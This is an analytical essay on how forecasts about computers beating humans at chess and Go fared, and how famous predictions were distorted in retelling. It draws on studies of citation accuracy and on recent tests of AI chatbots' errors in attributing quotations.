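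The team's own forecast was much the same. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) predicted that their next machine would beat the world champion, "perhaps as soon as 1992". They had reason to be confident, because Deep Thought had beaten the grandmaster Larsen ten months after Kasparov, asked in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, had said "No way".

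They also showed their reasoning. Looking one turn further ahead multiplied the work by about six and had so far added about 200 rating points. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and played at about 2600. A machine that examined a billion a second would be about 1,300 times as fast, enough for four more turns (log 1,300 / log 6) and 800 more points. That gave a rating of 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's best.

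The extrapolation failed partly because the machine was late and slower than planned. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, the same calculation gives a rating of about 3220, still some 320 points above Kasparov's. A player with that advantage should score about 86 per cent, but Deep Blue scored 58 per cent in the 1997 match. Although six games are a small sample, the result suggests that each extra turn of search added less strength near the top than it had lower down.

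### Go in 2035, or "eventually"

For about twenty years before AlphaGo, Levy told "anyone who would listen" that computers would reach world champion level at Go in about 2035. His date was 19 years too late if Lee Sedol counts as the champion, or 18 if Ke Jie does. He admitted and explained the mistake in his HuffPost article, published between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee.

His main reason had been that strong Go players often can't put their judgement into words. He doubted that programmers could make rapid progress if they could not extract this knowledge from experts. He said he had not considered that Demis Hassabis, whom he called a genius games player, would decide to work on Go.

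This gives one man too much credit. AlphaGo had learned from strong players' games rather than their explanations, but chess programmers had done something similar by 1990. Hsu and colleagues had a computer adjust about 120 numbers in Deep Thought's method of judging positions until the moves the program rated best matched those masters had played in 900 games. Their technique was far simpler than AlphaGo's, but it showed that programmers did not have to rely on experts' explanations.

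In the July 2014 print version of their IEEE Spectrum article, *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) made a safer forecast, that programs would "eventually perform as well as Go's human grand masters". They rated programs as equal to the best professionals on the 9-by-9 board, where their own program Fuego had beaten the leading player Chou Chun-hsun on even terms in 2009, but only as strong amateurs on the full board. They hoped to close the gap by adding "a dash of knowledge" to random playouts. AlphaGo, which used far more learned knowledge, beat Lee twenty months later. Their forecast was correct, came from experts and appeared in a widely read magazine, but it is less quotable because it gave no date.

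Extending the trend in handicaps would have given a date for programs to beat professionals on even terms, but that date moved about fifteen years later between March 2012 and November 2015, as the event approached. Programs beat professionals with nine stones in 2008 and with four in March 2012, a gain of about 1.4 stones a year. At that rate they would have won on even terms in early 2015, some months before AlphaGo did. In 2014, Crazy Stone still needed four stones, which lowered the rate to about 0.9 stones a year and moved the date to late 2018. In November 2015, DolBaram needed six stones to beat Lian Xiao, and the same method gave about 2030, although AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in private. These calculations are rough because the professionals differed in strength.

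### The record side by side

The table uses the match against Lee for Go and playing strength, not titles, for chess.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averbakh, 1963 | Machine competes with grandmasters by about 1998 | 1988 | 10 years too late | Winter |
| Smyslov, 1963 | No machine plays better than a man | False | No date | Winter |
| Bronstein, 1963 | Separate championships by 2000 | 1974 | None | Winter |
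| Horowitz and Rothenberg, 1963 | Humans keep the title for centuries, without a superfast computer | Condition not met | Untested | Winter |
| Fischer, 1968 | Computer can eventually be champion | True | No date | Winter |
| McCarthy, 1968 | Program beats Levy by 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early | Computer History Museum |
| Levy, 1973 | No International Master program before 2000 | 1988 | At least 12 years too late | Afflictor |
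| Berliner, 1989 | Program stronger than Kasparov by 1992 or 1993 | 1997 | 4 or 5 years too early | Rocks; The Spectator |
| Edmonton median, 1989 | Program beats champion in about 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late | Phelps and Whitley |
| Deep Thought's builders, 1990 | Perhaps as soon as 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early | Hsu and colleagues |
| Hyatt, 1993 | Between 2010 and 2020 | 1997 | 13 to 23 years too late | Phelps and Whitley |
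| Levy, 1990s onwards | Champion-level Go in about 2035 | 2016 | 19 years too late | HuffPost |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014 | Go programs eventually match grandmasters | True | No date | Schaeffer and colleagues |

Every dated error here is smaller than Simon's 30 years or Hut's 80, as is Ken Thompson's error of fourteen years about chess.

### How a few bad misses come to dominate

Survivorship can produce this contrast even if nobody misquotes anything. Suppose forecasts fall into groups according to the size of their error. Let *e* be the error in a group, *f* the number of forecasts in it, and *q* the chance that people will later quote any one of them. The average error among remembered forecasts is then

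remembered average = Σ(*e* × *f* × *q*) / Σ(*f* × *q*)

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. If every forecast has the same chance of being quoted, *q* cancels out and the remembered average equals the true one. If people prefer to quote large errors, the remembered average is higher.

In an invented example, experts make 100 forecasts.

| Error | Forecasts made | Chance of being quoted | Forecasts quoted, on average |
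|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 70 | 2% | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 80 years | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The average error across all the forecasts is (70 × 3 + 20 × 20 + 10 × 80) / 100, or 14.1 years. Among the quoted forecasts, it is (1.4 × 3 + 4 × 20 + 8 × 80) / 13.4, or about 54 years. Forecasts that missed by 80 years make up 10% of the total but about 60% of those quoted, while the share that missed by only three years falls from 70% to about 10%.

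The result doesn't depend much on the exact chances of being quoted. If people quoted the worst forecasts only 40 per cent of the time, the remembered average would still be 43 years. Someone who knew the chances could undo the distortion by dividing the number of quoted forecasts in each group by *q*, which gives back 70, 20 and 10, but nobody knows the chances for real quotations.

### Selection in both directions

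Writers choose failed predictions that support their point. Those who think AI researchers promise too much quote Simon, and those who think progress takes experts by surprise quote Hut. In 1989 Rocks saw both kinds of failure in computer chess. He called the programmers' predictions "wildly optimistic" and added that every chess writer who had said "never" had eventually been proved wrong.

Suppose that in each group of the invented example, half the forecasts were too early and half too late. The experts as a whole would then have no bias towards optimism or pessimism. But a writer who collected only the early forecasts, even if they were all quoted accurately, would find that the experts people remember expected success 54 years too soon. Collecting only the late ones would give an error of 54 years in the other direction.

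Either writer could cite Levy, who won his bet against researchers who expected too much but was nineteen years too pessimistic about Go. A forecaster looking back has another reason to be selective. In 2016 Levy described most of his public predictions as "spot on" and mentioned the bets and 1997, but not his Edmonton prediction of 2014.

The forecasts in the table are also a selection, because they came from searching for predictions about chess and Go. Winter's come from printed sources that a chess historian and his readers found interesting, and Hyatt's from a discussion that happens to survive online. The table omits players who expected a machine champion in the 1990s but told only their friends. Its hits and misses therefore can't be used to calculate how often experts were right, and its smaller errors do not prove that most experts were nearly right. The Edmonton median is the only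 entry that summarises a known number of answers to one question.

A more systematic search helps find these predictions, though it can't recover unpublished ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers gathered from literature dating from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, a much harder target than winning at a board game. Armstrong and Sotala found that the experts contradicted one another, that their dates looked no different from those of non-experts, and that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away.

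## How the quotations changed in retelling, compared

Most of the famous predictions about chess and Go failed, and people changed most of them in retelling. The table gives the original wording of eight predictions and the most common change to each. The choice of most common change is based on only a handful of retellings per prediction, because nobody has counted them all. The scores in the last column apply to the original wording.

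| Speaker and date | Source | Event predicted | Condition or hedge | Commonest distortion | Was the original right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, with Newell, 1957 | Banquet talk, printed in 1958 | Computer becomes world chess champion within ten years | "Unless the rules bar it" | Loss of the condition | No, about 30 years too early |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | RAND paper | No significant progress at chess | Digital computers only | "Not yet" becomes "never" | No |
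| Hofstadter, 1979 | *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | No program that only plays chess beats everyone | A speculation that he might revise | Loss of the warning | No |
| Kasparov, 1989 | French magazine interview | No machine ever beats him | None | None of substance | No |
| Hut, 1997 | Newspaper interview | Computer beats humans at Go in a hundred years | "May"; "maybe even longer" | Astrophysicist becomes "AI experts" | No, about 80 years too late |
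| Conference audience, 2012 | Show of hands | Computer beats people at Go, at various dates | None recorded | Audience becomes 33 Turing Award winners | One man was right; nobody counted the rest |
| Coulom, 2014 | Magazine interview | Go program wins without a handicap in ten years | "Maybe"; he disliked making predictions | One programmer becomes "experts" | No, about 8 years too late |
| 42 machine-learning researchers, 2016 | Survey | Even odds that a program can beat the best Go players by about 2034 | After training on no more games than they have played | Loss of the training limit | Too early to say |

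Six of the eight predictions were wrong in their original wording, so correcting a quotation rarely makes the prediction accurate. It usually changes who made the mistake or how sweeping the mistake was.

### Five changes that recur

Some writers mistake a bystander for an expert because they assume that anyone quoted in an article about a field works in it, as Tech Insider did with Hut. Others present one person's view as a whole field's. DeepMind made a claim about what "experts" had thought, but its only recent source was Coulom. Writers also drop conditions because the sentence reads just as well without them, and so Malik's column on Simon's prediction never mentions the rules. When a writer leaves the date off a description of existing machines, "not yet" becomes "never", which is how Alvin Toffler came to write that Dreyfus thought no computer would ever play even amateur chess. Reporters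 lose the limits of a survey question when they shorten the task to a word, as Robotics Law Journal did in writing "Go" for a task that required a program to learn from no more games than a person plays.

These changes can all happen without anyone meaning to mislead. A writer who is short of space cuts qualifications first, and may shorten "Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone" to "experts".

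### Retellings that stayed accurate

Kasparov's denial has stayed almost unchanged in retelling. It had no condition that a retelling could drop, and writers have little reason to replace his name with "experts" because his name is why they quote him. Hofstadter's prediction has also kept its meaning, despite Davis's copying errors and the missing warning. Other quotations were reported accurately in some publications but not in others. Smithsonian, for example, gave Hut's profession and both his hedges, but two months later Tech Insider credited his view to AI experts.

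Some errors even flatter the speaker, such as the version in which Simon predicted only that a computer would beat "a grand master".

Easy access to the original doesn't explain which quotations were repeated accurately. Simon's talk was in print within months, but writers still got the speaker, the year or the occasion wrong.

The table can't show how often retellings are wrong, because people look hardest at a quotation when they already suspect a problem. Measuring that rate requires checking quotations that weren't chosen for their errors, as researchers have done for scientific papers.

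### Quotation errors in scientific papers

In this research, a quotation is any claim supported by a reference, whether or not it uses the source's words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked 32,074 such claims against their cited sources. They estimated that 16.9 per cent of the claims were wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). About half of the errors were serious, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all. An early study found a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose cited sources never mentioned the condition. A milder error changed "42 abscesses in 40 patients" to "42 patients".

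The total also includes secondary quotations, in which a writer cites a review article for a finding that comes from another source. These made up 5.3 per cent of quotations in the studies that counted them. Citing Tech Insider for Hut's prediction is also a secondary quotation.

The error rate did not improve between 1984 and 2022. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put it at 25.4 per cent and the same researchers' 2025 review put it at 16.9 per cent, but the fall comes from a change of method. Many of the studies had counted references rather than the separate claims attached to them, so in 2025 Baethge and Jergas assumed an average of 1.56 claims per reference. With the same correction, the 2015 figure becomes 17.0 per cent.

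That correction is one reason for caution about the exact figure, because the studies that needed it came out at 12.7 per cent and the others at 21.5. Results also varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 per cent. Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, though raters agreed fairly well in the seven studies that measured agreement. Baethge and Jergas think their estimate is more likely too low than too high, partly because many studies recorded only the first error in each quotation.

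There is less evidence from other fields. *MyCites*, a proposal for flagging inaccurate citations, describes a check of 306 citations in ecology. The cited article did not support the claim at all in 7.2 per cent of them. In another 11.1 per cent, the article was ambiguous and could sometimes be read as supporting the opposite claim.

Most retellings of the chess and Go predictions appeared in newspapers, magazines and blogs, which usually lack the reviewers and reference lists that scientific papers have. The retellings are therefore probably less accurate, but the medical figure can't confirm this, because Baethge and Jergas left out studies of quotations on the web.

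### What copied misprints reveal

A writer who never checks the original can't notice that a retelling has changed it. *Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, uses repeated misprints in references to estimate how many scientists check the originals they cite. A famous 1973 physics paper had 4,300 citations, and 196 of them contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. People seldom make the same mistake independently, so most of these 196 writers had probably copied the reference from another paper.

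If everyone who introduced a misprint had read the original, and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers would be 45/196, or 23 per cent. Simkin and Roychowdhury then built a model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper. The author looks up the original with probability *R* and otherwise copies what is there, and in either case may add a new misprint. With *N* citations, *T* misprints and *D* different misprints, the model gives

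*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 0.22

This assumes that the share of citations with misprints has levelled off. Without that assumption the answer is 17 per cent, and the researchers settled on about 20 per cent.

The estimate is open to several objections. Someone can read a paper and still copy the reference from another bibliography to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that this is rare, but they have no data on it. They also count anyone who took the reference from a reliable database as a reader, so the true share of readers could be even lower. But they concede in *An introduction to the theory of citing* that citations with misprints are less likely than others to come from people who read the paper.

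They also overstated how unlikely a coincidence is. A four-digit page number with one wrong digit can take 36 forms (4 × 9), not the 10,000 they gave. Even so, 196 misprints spread evenly over 36 forms would produce five or six of each, far fewer than 78.

Other methods give very different answers. *Theory of citing* (2011), a later paper on the same work, describes a study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. According to *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, 34 of those papers (23 per cent) repeated the book's error. That suggests about a quarter of authors copied, rather than four-fifths, although some of the others may have copied from a third source that had the title right.

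A study by Hoerman and Nowicke is closer to the case of famous predictions because it followed a quoted passage. They found seven papers that cited an earlier work by Cole and Cole and quoted the same words of Ortega that it did. Six had apparently copied the passage from Cole and Cole, though seven papers are too few to give a reliable rate of copying.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a single medical claim through the papers that discussed it. The claim was that muscle in patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis produces β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscle. Greenberg found 242 papers, with 675 citations among them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

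Ten of the papers contained experimental data on whether the protein was there. Four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. In a measured example of survivorship, the supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten, or about 50 each, while the critical ones received about two each.

Most of the claim's apparent support came through papers that had no data. Four review articles by one research group appeared in 95 per cent of all citation chains. Greenberg calls this amplification. Wikipedia's use of Elon Musk's tweet as a source for what experts had thought about Go is a small example.

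The wording also grew stronger. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits came before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations given for that claim about timing were to papers that did not discuss it. Coulom's "maybe ten years" similarly became "at least a decade".

Greenberg studied only one claim, so his results can't show how common such distortions are. He had to interpret each statement himself, though a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers. His figure of 220,553 chains of supportive citations exaggerates the scale, because there were only 636 supportive citations and the number of chains grows much faster than the number of citations. A paper can also go uncited for good reasons, such as poor methods, but Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in the four papers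 that everyone cited.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies Greenberg's method to 51 studies of a lung operation and finds a similar pattern. Surgeons who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned it received two citations. The paper's phrase "frenzy of mutual citation" suggests that the researchers had taken a side themselves.

The date of 2027 for Go has no traceable origin. A reviewer quoted in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* notes the same problem with a much-repeated claim about suicide among doctors, for which "no single primary source of the claim could be identified".

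### Looking a prediction up with a chatbot

Many people now check a quotation by asking a chatbot or an AI search tool. Researchers tested these tools on news stories in 2025 and 2026, though not on old predictions about games.

In February 2025, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of 200 news articles from excerpts. More than 60 per cent of the 1,600 answers were wrong, and the error rate ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. An ordinary Google search returned every original article within its first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times. The researchers ran each query once, and some publishers had blocked some of the tools, but a tool without access could have responded that it was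 unable to identify the article.

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) examined quotations in answers from four AI assistants. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked the assistants news questions in May and June 2025 and checked the answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant errors in the quotations, ranging from 4 per cent for Copilot to 20 per cent for Gemini.

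The mistakes resemble those that people make. ChatGPT attributed his economy minister's words to Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, although the article it cited named the right person. It also quoted Justin Trudeau, the former Canadian prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do," and the catchier phrase probably came from news reports summarising his remarks.

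The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also reported that, in the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months.

By February 2026 the best chatbots were answering most news questions correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, and four scored above 90 per cent. Only 67 of the 12,600 answers were wrong mainly because they attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, and 23 because they dropped a qualifier such as "proposed". Scores were 16 or 17 points lower when the chatbots had no list of answers to choose from.

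More than 70 per cent of the errors occurred because a chatbot found no relevant source or found a different one from the story in question. When it found the right source, it almost always answered correctly. For old predictions, the right source is often harder to find than a retelling. A chatbot that found Tech Insider's article but not Johnson's could repeat the opening of Tech Insider's article accurately and still mislead the user about who had predicted a century.

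The wording of a question also affects a chatbot's accuracy. In a further test, the researchers added a false detail, such as a wrong attribution, to each question. Their summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), reports that the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96 per cent to 19–70 per cent. A question about why AI experts in the 1990s thought Go would take a century already contains the misattribution. It is safer to ask who made the prediction and where it first appeared.

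Chatbots do much worse from memory. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to attribute thousands of quotations without searching the web. Even the strongest got only about a quarter right. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in nearly all the models that offered it, which may have lowered the scores. Models did better with famous authors, so they may be more likely to recognise Kasparov's words than Hut's.

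Chatbots name their sources more often when asked to. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four chatbots with web search about 140 Canadian news articles. By default, 28 per cent of the answers named a Canadian source in the text. When the prompt requested sources, the share rose to between 74 and 97 per cent, depending on the chatbot. A named source can still be wrong, so the user has to open it and find the sentence.

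Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to expect than to how often they happen now. Baethge and Jergas point out that AI could both spread quotation errors and help people find them.

### Five steps from the source

Suppose that each person who retells a prediction works only from the previous version and keeps its condition with probability 0.8. The condition then survives *n* retellings with probability 0.8ⁿ, so about a third of versions five retellings from the source still have it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the prediction also has a hedge that survives independently with the same probability, about 11 per cent of those versions keep both.

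The 0.8 is an assumption, but it is close to the figure from the medical studies. If each step introduces errors into 16.9 per cent of quotations, about 40 per cent are still free of errors after five steps (0.831⁵).

Real chains differ, partly because some writers go back to the original. If a fifth of writers do so at each step, in line with Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate, and they too keep the condition with probability 0.8, about half of the versions at the fifth step still have it. The share, *s*, eventually levels off at 44 per cent, the solution to *s* = 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8*s*).

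Chains of retelling also branch, and hundreds of people may copy one version while nobody copies another. Whether a condition survives can therefore depend on a single popular writer, just as one misprint accounted for 78 of the 196 misprints in the physics citations.

A qualification is also easier to lose when it is in a separate sentence. A writer who copies Simon's whole sentence keeps the clause about the rules, but Coulom's dislike of predictions came in its own sentence, which is easy to cut. Quotations are often more striking without their qualifications, which gives people more reason to repeat them.

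Several of the famous distortions arose in a single step, and the writers evidently had access to the source. Tech Insider took Hut's remark from the 1997 article, DeepMind's researchers cited the *Wired* interview directly, and SIGART dropped the word "still" when quoting Dreyfus's own paper. Gradual distortion over many retellings is therefore a poor explanation for these cases, and a retelling that cites the original may still be wrong.

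### Distortion and survivorship together

Distorted retellings made Hut's remark look like expert opinion. It also looked typical because hardly anyone quotes what Go programmers said, so a reader who learns that Hut was an astrophysicist may still assume that they agreed with him. Similarly, even an accurate quotation of Simon, including his condition, can leave readers believing that most AI researchers in 1957 expected a computer champion within ten years.

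Collecting more quotations doesn't necessarily help, because distortion can make one prediction look like several. The New York Times attributed the prediction that Go would take about a century to Hut, an astrophysicist, while Tech Insider attributed it to "AI experts" and IT Varsity to "computer scientists". A reader who found all three could easily count them as independent forecasts, although they all come from Hut's remark.
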